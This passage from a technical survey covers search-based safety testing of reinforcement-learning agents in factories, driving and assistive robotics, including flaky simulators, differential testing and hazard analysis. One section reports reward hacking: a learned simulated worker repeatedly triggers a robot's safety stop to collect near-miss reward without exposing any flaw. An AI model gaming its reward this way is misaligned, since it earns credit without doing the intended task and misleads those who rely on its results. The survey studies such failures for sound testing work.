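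Such rules save simulation time but can exclude real mistakes. In this example, the worker cannot press a button while holding the part, although a real person might use a free hand or an elbow. But the override button stays available, so the search can find accidents in which the worker has switched off the protection.

Even when the worker's behaviour is restricted, the search can miss hazards. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) presents a method that first derives unsafe action sequences from a simplified formal model, small enough to analyse exhaustively, and then checks them in a detailed simulation. Huck found that this method generally did better than tree search guided by the risk measure, though tree search had advantages in some cases. The method can still miss hazards that the simplified model leaves out.

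### A mobile robot with a gap between its scanner fields

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) studies a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. Ceiling cameras track the robot and the worker. The robot's controller predicts how both will move and plans a path around the worker. If this fails, laser scanners at the front and back of the robot trigger a safety stop. The researchers connected the actual control program to a simulator.

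At every step, the simulated worker chose a walking speed of up to 1.5 m/s and a turning rate. Tree search is less suited to continuous choices like these, so the researchers trained the worker with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) had also reported that, in driving tests, deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search and did so more efficiently. Like the adversaries that Phan and colleagues trained against teams of transport robots, the worker learned to respond to what the robot did.

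In one of the accidents it learned to cause, the worker waits until the front of the robot has passed and then steps into the gap between the front and rear scanner fields. Neither scanner detects the worker in time, and the robot keeps moving. The oracle counted steps into the robot's side, but it ignored collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, because those reveal no flaw in the robot. A tester could confirm that the gap caused the collision by extending the fields in the simulation and repeating the worker's movements.

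The researchers tested three starting positions with no scanner, a 1.25-metre scanner field and a 2-metre field. Each run had 20,000 episodes of up to 30 seconds. They compared random movements with two versions of the learned worker. One version received the risk score at every step and added it up, and the other received only the highest score at the end of the episode. To measure variety, they sorted collisions into nine kinds by direction, speed and whether the scanner had been triggered.

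| | Random movements | Learned, added-up score | Learned, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with more collisions than random | – | 19 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Kinds of collision found with a scanner, over six set-ups | 35 of 54 | 37 of 54 | 38 of 54 |
| Average hours per run, depending on the set-up | – | 42 to 78 | 20 to 53 |

The workers with learned behaviour caused more collisions but hardly more kinds of collision. Huck and colleagues had expected even less variety, because a learner can keep repeating one successful way of causing a collision. They argue that more collisions of each kind still make detection more reliable. That would help a tester who can run only a few hundred episodes, but with 20,000 episodes, a second collision of the same kind adds little. Without a scanner, all three methods found every kind of collision, so random movements were enough to find them.

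To find more varied collisions, the researchers suggest rewarding those that differ from earlier ones. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) uses quality-diversity search, the approach behind MAP-Elites, to generate varied failures in human-robot interaction. One of its examples is a kitchen robot that works well in a user study but drops a pot of boiling water in a home where the stove is far from the sink.

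### How the tester cheated

The worker with the added-up score often learned to walk in front of the robot until the scanner triggered a stop, step out of the field so that the robot started again, and repeat this until time ran out. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. The robot stopped correctly every time, so the behaviour exposed no flaw.

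Keeping the worker near the moving robot is attractive because it can score as much as a collision. A collision scores between 100 and 200 points but ends the episode. While the robot is moving, each step with the worker 1.25 metres away scores *e*^(−1.25), or 0.29 points, so about 350 such steps score as much as a slow collision. If a step lasts 50 milliseconds, as in the 2020 study, this takes 17.5 seconds, and an episode can last 30 seconds.

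With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, however, an endless series of these steps is worth only 0.29/(1 − 0.99), or 29 points, which is less than an immediate collision. A worker that still preferred near misses would then have settled on their steady reward before discovering what a collision was worth. The same behaviour can therefore come from a badly designed reward or from too little exploration.

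Huck and colleagues first ended episodes in which the worker stayed in the scanner field for a long time without a collision. This reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. They then counted only the highest score in each episode, so that repeating a near miss no longer raised the total, and saw no more reward hacking. The runs also became 19% to 61% shorter.

Rewarding only the highest score in an episode does not help if the score ranks situations wrongly. The search in the cell with the safety mat used the highest score and still settled on a harmless contact. Rewarding only the highest score also delays the reward until the end of the episode, which can make it harder for the learner to work out which movement mattered. Another option is a reward that stays negative until the requirement is broken, like the one Akazaki and colleagues used for falsification. With this kind of reward,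 prolonging a near miss only lowers the total reward.

### When the robot has learned as well

With a conventional mobile robot, an engineer can close the gap between the scanner fields and repeat the search. If the fault is in a learned policy, the engineer has to retrain the policy and search the whole range of behaviour again, since retraining can introduce new failures. The tester should also run the search with and without the safety scanner, because a scanner that stops the robot in time to protect the worker hides the policy's fault.

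*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) notes that simulated people often replace real ones when robots train by reinforcement learning, so the quality of the simulation directly affects the policy. A robot trained this way may fail when someone moves differently from the simulated people it trained with. A search that isn't limited to plausible human behaviour will find many such failures that would never occur in practice, but a tester who reuses the simulated people from training will miss the failures caused by their unrealistic behaviour.

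*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tests a learned robot this way, but in care rather than in a factory. A robot arm mounted on a seat has to scratch an itch on a person's arm whose location only the person knows. The robot learned with PPO and succeeded almost every time with the simulated person it had trained with. The researchers then trained other simulated people to make the robot fail while still moving naturally.

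Their method, RIGID, judges naturalness with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the new movements from those of the original simulated person. The new person's policy π maximises

$$-R(\pi) - \lambda\,D(\pi)$$

where *R* is the robot's reward, *D* measures how far the movements depart from the original ones, and λ sets the importance of naturalness. Suppose one behaviour costs the robot 80 points of reward with a departure of 4, and another costs it 50 points with a departure of 1. At λ = 5 the first wins by 60 to 45, and at λ = 20 the second wins by 30 to 0. RIGID repeats the training for many values of λ and draws a curve of the worst result for the robot at each level of naturalness. A smaller area under the curve means a more robust robot.

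The search found many failures with movements that the discriminator often took for the original person's. He et al. also had eight inexperienced users try the robot in virtual reality, while one of the researchers, acting as an expert, deliberately tried to make it fail. At the same level of naturalness, RIGID's simulated people reduced the robot's performance more than either the users or the expert did. The expert found one of two robots easier to make fail, simply by extending an arm, and the curve had also ranked that robot as less robust.

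The table compares ways of making the robot more robust.

| Training | Area under the curve | Success with ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.630 | 100% |
| Randomised human policies | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, trained on a range of human behaviour | 0.668 | 95% |
| Further training on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 100% |

Further training on the failures gave the best result on both measures. He and colleagues write that the existing methods also improved robustness, but in their own figures PALM was worse than standard training. The best result also needs some caution, because they used RIGID both to supply the failures for training and to measure the improvement, as Pang and colleagues did with MDPFuzz in their repair.

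"Natural" here means similar to a simulated person trained together with a robot. Fifteen users broadly agreed with the discriminator about which movements resembled that person's, but this does not show that real patients move that way. The discriminator also scores each moment separately, so it cannot detect when normal postures follow one another in an unnatural sequence.

No comparable search against a reinforcement-learned factory robot seems to have been published. Recent benchmarks place learned robot arms near people who follow set activities. In *HRIBench* (2026), policies often continued their original plan after a person intruded, bringing the robot dangerously close. In *HARP-Bench* (2026), collisions with the person made up 22% to 27% of the learned policies' failures. Adding demonstrations with people present raised average performance on tasks with people from 0.10 to only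 0.15. Failures this frequent can be found without a guided search, but such a search could still identify which human actions lead to a collision and which only spoil the task.

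## The cases compared: what makes faults hard to search for

The table sets the eight cases side by side, using the main experiment where a case had several.

| Case | What the search varies | Fitness signal | Test oracle | Validity check | Test budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole and mountain car | Joined and altered episodes | Reward, predicted failure, the agent's certainty | Cart or car crosses a border | Replay with the trained agent | About 5,400 episodes (cart-pole) or 2,900 (mountain car) |
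| Race track | 12 numbers that shape the track | Predicted crash risk | Car hits a wall | Track must not cross itself | Until the first crash, 5 episodes in the median case |
| Parking | 24 numbers for the layout | Predicted failure score | Collision, or not parked in time | Placement rules, further training on failed layouts | 50 or 100 episodes |
| City driving | 63 numbers for traffic, weather and so on | Reward or novelty, depending on the method | Collision, or destination not reached | A second driving agent completes the task | 12 hours, about 2,000 episodes |
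| Cruise control and reactor | Input signals over time | Robustness value | Broken requirement | Limits on the inputs | 300 simulations per search |
| Factory transport | Positions of four obstacles | Total reward | Unfinished deliveries | No enclosed robot or workstation | 500 generations per training round |
| Robot arm with a USB plug | Shape of the plug | Success rate over 128 attempts | Plug not in the socket | A retrained copy succeeds | 100 shapes, 12,800 attempts |
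| People beside robots | The worker's movements | Distance, robot speed, contact force | Contact with the moving robot | Limits on movements and their order | 200 to 20,000 episodes |

The methods can't be ranked by their search budgets. The race-track search needed only five episodes because its predictor had already learned from 150,000 training episodes. The agents also fail random tests at different rates, from one episode in three in cart-pole to one in 2,700 on the race track. Random testing did well in city driving partly because the agent there failed so often.

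In the driving cases, most failures are collisions, which a simulator detects at the moment of contact. Many manufacturing failures can't be detected from a single event like this. Whether an order is late depends on its due date or on the schedule that a better controller would have produced. A part can leave a robot cell with a hairline crack even though the arm put it in the right place, and an oracle that checks only positions would miss the crack.

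Failures also differ in how serious they are. A single crash can outweigh years of good driving, so searching for the worst case suits automated driving. A factory can usually tolerate one dropped part but not one in every fifty, so its engineers also need to know how often failures occur and under which conditions.

### Failures that are not crashes

To call a late order a failure, a tester has to show that the agent could have done better. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) get this evidence from a simple program that solves the task before the agent does. Their task is the video game Super Mario Bros. The program tries one action after another until it completes the level, and whenever the character dies, it goes back to the last point where it had another choice.

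A boundary state is a point on the program's successful route where a different action led only to death. It would typically be the edge of a pit, where the character has to jump to survive. To test an agent, Tappler and colleagues replay the program's actions up to a boundary state and let the agent play the next 40 steps. An agent that could only run and jump to the right died in 10% of these tests, and one with more actions died in about 38%. Letting the agent take over a few steps before or after the boundary state revealed deaths at points where tests from the exact boundary state had shown none.

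Every test on the route is solvable, because the program kept the character alive from there. The exact position of the boundary is less certain, because the program used only two actions and may have abandoned positions from which a step to the left would have saved the character.

The same idea works for lateness. Suppose an order is due in eight hours, and a program finds a schedule that takes seven and a half. It also finds that if a long polishing job starts at hour three, every continuation it tries finishes late. A tester could hand control to the learned scheduler at hour three and count a late finish as a failure, since the order could have been finished on time. The test requires only the on-time schedule, so it works even in a large plant, where nobody could prove that the polishing job always causes a delay.

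Tappler and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to generate new runs from the successful route, and compared the rewards of these runs with the agents' rewards from many points in the level. After 20,000 training episodes, none of the agents came close to earning as much as these runs. When a run earns more than an agent from the same point, it shows that the agent missed reward it could have earned, even if it survived.

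He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, use a second agent for this comparison. A fuzzer first spends two hours looking for crashes and logs everything the agent under test does. A "challenger" then learns from that log alone, with no further simulation. Finally, both agents start from the same situations, and the method reports a problem whenever

$$R_{\text{challenger}} > R_{\text{agent}} + \delta$$

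where *R* is the total reward of an episode and δ is the smallest difference that matters. This is self-referential differential testing: two programs do the same task, and one of them has learned only from the other's record.

Across five benchmark tasks, the method reported about 2,500 problems per task, on average 50% more than the best of three crash-finding fuzzers that used the same challenger as their oracle. These numbers look less impressive given that the researchers set δ to zero, so it counts as a problem if the challenger reaches the hilltop in mountain car just one step earlier. The average rewards of the two mountain-car agents differed by less than two points, yet the method reported 3,752 problems, which fell into three or four patterns of behaviour. A factory would set δ high enough to count only delays that cost money.

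Differential testing would also suit a job shop scheduler. If a challenger finishes the same order an hour sooner, it shows that the scheduler was slower than necessary. However, the comparison is only as reliable as the reward. If the reward includes speed but not scratches, a challenger that finishes sooner by handling parts roughly will look like the better agent.

He and colleagues also argue that a challenger's failure to win confirms that the agent is close to the best possible. That claim is too strong because the training method they recommend keeps the challenger close to actions in the agent's log. If the agent never tried the quick route, the challenger probably won't find it either.

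### Tests that change their verdict

One run is enough to judge a test only if the test gives the same result every time. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving network and settings. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number of violations changed between runs. At one four-way stop, the car passed safely in one run, hit a red car in another and got stuck in a third. The researchers had removed randomness from the network, so they attribute the differences to the simulator. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, each scenario gave the same result in every run.

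In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that the share of tests that switched between pass and fail when repeated ranged from 1% to 74% across five combinations of simulator and driving system. The set-up that checked only lane keeping was the most stable. In one CARLA test, the car drove normally in one run, but in another it left the road for no apparent reason, crossed a parking lot and hit a building.

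Randomness can also come from the controller or the software around it. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes an elevator dispatcher that assigns cars with a genetic algorithm, a mobile robot whose internal messages arrive with varying delays, and a robot arm whose policy turns random noise into movements. Fixing the random seed can make the dispatcher's choices repeatable but can't remove the mobile robot's message delays.

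When results vary, the tester has to estimate how often each test fails. Suppose the agent fails in 20% of runs in one parking layout and in 50% of runs in another. The number of failures *X* in *n* independent runs follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k\,(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The tester picks a threshold number of failures and assigns a layout to the 50% group if it fails at least that many times. The table shows how often this puts a layout in the wrong group.

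| Runs per layout | Threshold | 20% layout taken for 50% | 50% layout taken for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 failure | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 4 failures | 12% | 17% |
| 20 | 7 failures | 9% | 6% |
| 28 | 10 failures | 4% | 4% |

To keep both errors below 5%, the tester needs at least 28 runs. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each in CARLA, so 28 runs of one such scenario would take about six hours.

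Finding out whether a test can fail at all takes fewer runs. If it fails in 10% of runs, 22 runs give a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure, by the same calculation as for random testing.

Random results mislead the tester and also misdirect the search. Suppose 1,000 harmless configurations each fail in 1% of runs because of simulator noise. If each is run once, about ten fail, and a genetic algorithm makes these ten the parents of the next generation, although they are no harder than the other 990.

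Amini and colleagues measured the effect on random testing by comparing a version that ran each test once with one that ran each test several times and kept the worst result. The repeated version found between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up. Part of the gain comes from running more simulations. Even so, failure counts are a poor basis for comparing two search methods unless both repeat their tests equally often.

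A tester could avoid some of these runs by repeating only the tests that a classifier marks as unstable. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise unstable tests from a single run, and these reached F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 82% to 96% in three set-ups.

Valle and colleagues instead shorten a failing test with delta debugging, which removes part of the test, reruns the rest, and keeps the shorter version if the same failure still occurs. They adapted the method to random systems by repeating the runs and comparing the results statistically. An elevator test can cover a whole day and thousands of passengers, only a few of whom may matter to the failure. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which the researchers attribute to removing events that added randomness.

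*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another approach, which runs tests in two simulators and prioritizes those on which both agree. This removes many false alarms, but it can also give low priority to a real fault that shows up only in the more detailed simulator.

### Old tests on a retrained agent

Developers retrain an agent many times, and repeating the whole search after each change takes a lot of computation. An old failure may also no longer occur, as the out-of-date labels in the parking case showed. Testers therefore need to know which old tests are still useful.

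Betten and colleagues measured how well failures carry over between separately trained policies. They collected situations in which one policy failed but at least one other could avoid failing, and tried them on 20 further policies of similar strength. These tests made about 88% of the further policies fail in Space Invaders, but only about 25% in Breakout. All the policies came from the same training script, so the difference is largely due to the game. Some games evidently have situations that are hard for every policy, while in others the weaknesses vary from policy to policy.

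Selecting tests with several policies makes the collection harder, but the benefit shrinks quickly. With *m* policies, the highest possible difficulty score is (*m* − 1)/*m*, since at least one policy has to pass. The maximum is 0.8 for five policies, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty, and each step doubles the number of runs.

A retrained agent that passes its old tests may still have many faults. He et al. trained their agents further on the episodes in which the challenger had done better. They then reran the tests that had caused safety failures and ran a new search with the same fuzzer.

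| Task | Failures of the original agent | Repaired agent, same tests | Repaired agent, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain car | 167 | 0 | 37 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 1,184 | 118 | 265 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 154 | 40 | 106 |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 252 | 6 | 105 |

The repair removed 98% of the two-legged robot's failures when measured with the old tests, but only 58% when measured with the new search. For the one-legged robot, the figures are 74% and 31%. The repairs did reduce failures, but the old tests overstated the reduction in every task except cart-pole. A different fuzzer might find still more failures, as one did when Kang and colleagues retrained their walking robot.

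Randomness adds to the exaggeration. If 100 tests each failed once and have a 50% chance of failing, about 50 will pass when rerun on the same agent without retraining, which looks like a repair of half the failures. Rerunning the old agent alongside the new one exposes this error. Betten and colleagues avoided the problem by storing the random seed as part of each test, which works in their small games but would not have stabilised the CARLA scenarios.

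### Choosing which hazards to search for

A search looks only for the failures that its oracle and fitness function describe, so someone has to decide beforehand which hazards matter. In most of the eight cases, the researchers simply chose one, usually a collision or a low reward.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice more systematic by adapting system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use on conventional systems. An analyst starts with the losses to prevent, such as injury or property damage, and works back to the hazards that could cause them. The analyst then considers whether each control action could create a hazard if it is missing, unneeded or badly timed, or if it ends too soon or lasts too long.

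For a transport robot that carries glass bottles, an analysis of braking might produce the following list.

| Error in braking | Possible result | Score for a search |
|---|---|---|
| No braking | Robot hits a person | Smallest distance to a person |
| Braking without need | Bottles tip over | Hardest braking on a clear floor |
| Braking too late | Robot hits a shelf | Speed just before contact |
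| Brake released too soon | Robot rolls into a doorway | Distance covered after stopping |

Scoring only the distance to obstacles would not guide a search toward the tipped bottles, because in those cases the robot brakes hardest on an empty floor. Each hazard in the table therefore needs its own search, or at least its own score.

A neural network doesn't contain a separate braking rule that an analyst could examine. RL-STPA therefore divides the mission into phases and tests the trained agent in each one under disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and motor delays. Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated delivery drone, which had to fly past a tree in the obstacle phase.

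| Wind | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In calm air, the drone passed the tree every time but came closer than the permitted minimum of 0.25 metres. A test that counted only collisions would have missed these close passes, but the analysis caught them because the list of hazards included breaking the minimum distance.

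Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe in wind of up to 4.5 m/s, provided that the obstacles resemble those in training. Their evidence is thin, because with 20 flights per wind level, one failure is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence. They also tested a fixed grid of conditions rather than using a guided search, and left the results of retraining for later work. They acknowledge that their method relies on experts to choose the phases and can miss rare failures.

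STPA is most useful before a search begins, when it can provide a list of outcomes worth searching for. The search can then look for rare combinations of conditions that a fixed grid would miss.

### Realism in an industrial robot's tests

The best evidence from practitioners on whether simulated failures are realistic comes from ANYbotics, a company that makes four-legged inspection robots for industrial sites. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) adapted Surrealist, a search-based tool for testing drones, to the company's ANYmal robot. The paper treats the robot's navigation algorithms as black boxes and does not describe them as learned, so the results concern the realism of the tests more than the weaknesses of reinforcement learning.

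The search moves, resizes and rotates obstacles to make the robot pass as close to them as possible. A test fails if the robot doesn't reach its goal in time or if its safety system stops it just before a collision. In the pilot, the researchers generated 429 tests against an experimental algorithm, A, and ran the same tests on its successor, B. They then generated 422 tests against B.

| Algorithm | Tests generated against | Success | Safety stops |
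|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| B | A | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| B | B | 68.3% | 11.1% |

Khatiri and colleagues take the lower success rate in the last row as a sign that the search adapts to each algorithm's weaknesses. But the drop from 71.2% to 68.3% is small enough to be chance. The tests made for A were nearly as hard for B as the tests made for B, which is useful for a company comparing versions.

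In gaps narrower than 1.5 metres, the robot running algorithm A either drove in too aggressively and triggered a safety stop, or avoided gaps that were wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route. The fitness function guides the search only towards the first kind of failure, because a robot that turns away from a gap scores as safe, as did the parking car that stopped in the aisle.

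The company then used the tool for six months on five of its own algorithms, and eight engineers filled in a questionnaire. They rated the realism and relevance of the tests at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and all eight called the tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. Half had slight concerns about the gap between simulation and reality, and the rest had none. The engineers had reservations about the missing sensor noise, the lack of moving objects, and obstacles shaped like plain boxes and cylinders. One engineer would still repeat the tests on the real robot.

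These are opinions from one company, and five of the eight engineers knew the tool only from presentations and discussions. The performance figures from the six months are confidential. A stronger test would be to rebuild a random sample of simulated failures with real obstacles and count how many recur, as Goel and colleagues did with two printed plugs.

The engineers' trust in simulation also depends on the task. They considered the gap between simulation and reality manageable for navigation, where the robot steers around large objects using data that other software has already cleaned up. Picking up a part depends on contact and friction, which simulators reproduce less well, so it would be premature to trust simulation as much for a robot arm.

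### When a remedy for one difficulty worsens another

Stronger guidance usually produces more failures of fewer kinds. In city driving, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the smallest variety of failing drives. To isolate the effect, He and colleagues removed parts of their fitness function. Removing the reward for new behaviour in cart-pole reduced the number of reported problems by only 11% but halved the number of regions of the starting conditions they came from. In Acrobot, the search reported 59% fewer problems without the reward for a large gap between challenger and agent, while the number of regions fell by only 12%. The effects of the two parts were not as distinct in every task.

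Selecting the hardest tests has the same effect. Betten and colleagues compared their 2,500 most difficult tests with a varied collection that kept one test for each kind of behaviour. In the game Space Invaders, the most difficult tests led to about two distinct observations per test, compared with about 31 for the varied collection. In Asterix, 95% of attempts at the hardest tests failed, and a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes, so these tests largely measured how a policy differs from that one.

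A stronger search also exploits mistakes in its own score more thoroughly. The simulated worker's reward hacking and the misleading robustness values in cruise control both came from scores that did not match the danger. More computing would not have solved either problem, because the search would have kept moving in the wrong direction.

Validity checks become less reliable when results are random. Suppose two driving agents each fail a certain test in 20% of runs. In 16% of cases (0.2 × 0.8), the agent under test fails and the second agent passes. The check then reports a fault in the agent under test, even though the second agent shares it. Repeating the test with both agents would correct this but use up the budget.

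In the city-driving comparison, random testing ran 2,377 tests in 12 hours. If a tester ran each configuration 28 times with each of two agents, the same number of runs would cover only 42 configurations. Running every configuration once and repeating only those that fail would cover about 500, given the 6.6% failure rate of those random tests. However, a configuration in which the agent fails half the time would have an even chance of passing its first run, and the tester would then never run it again.
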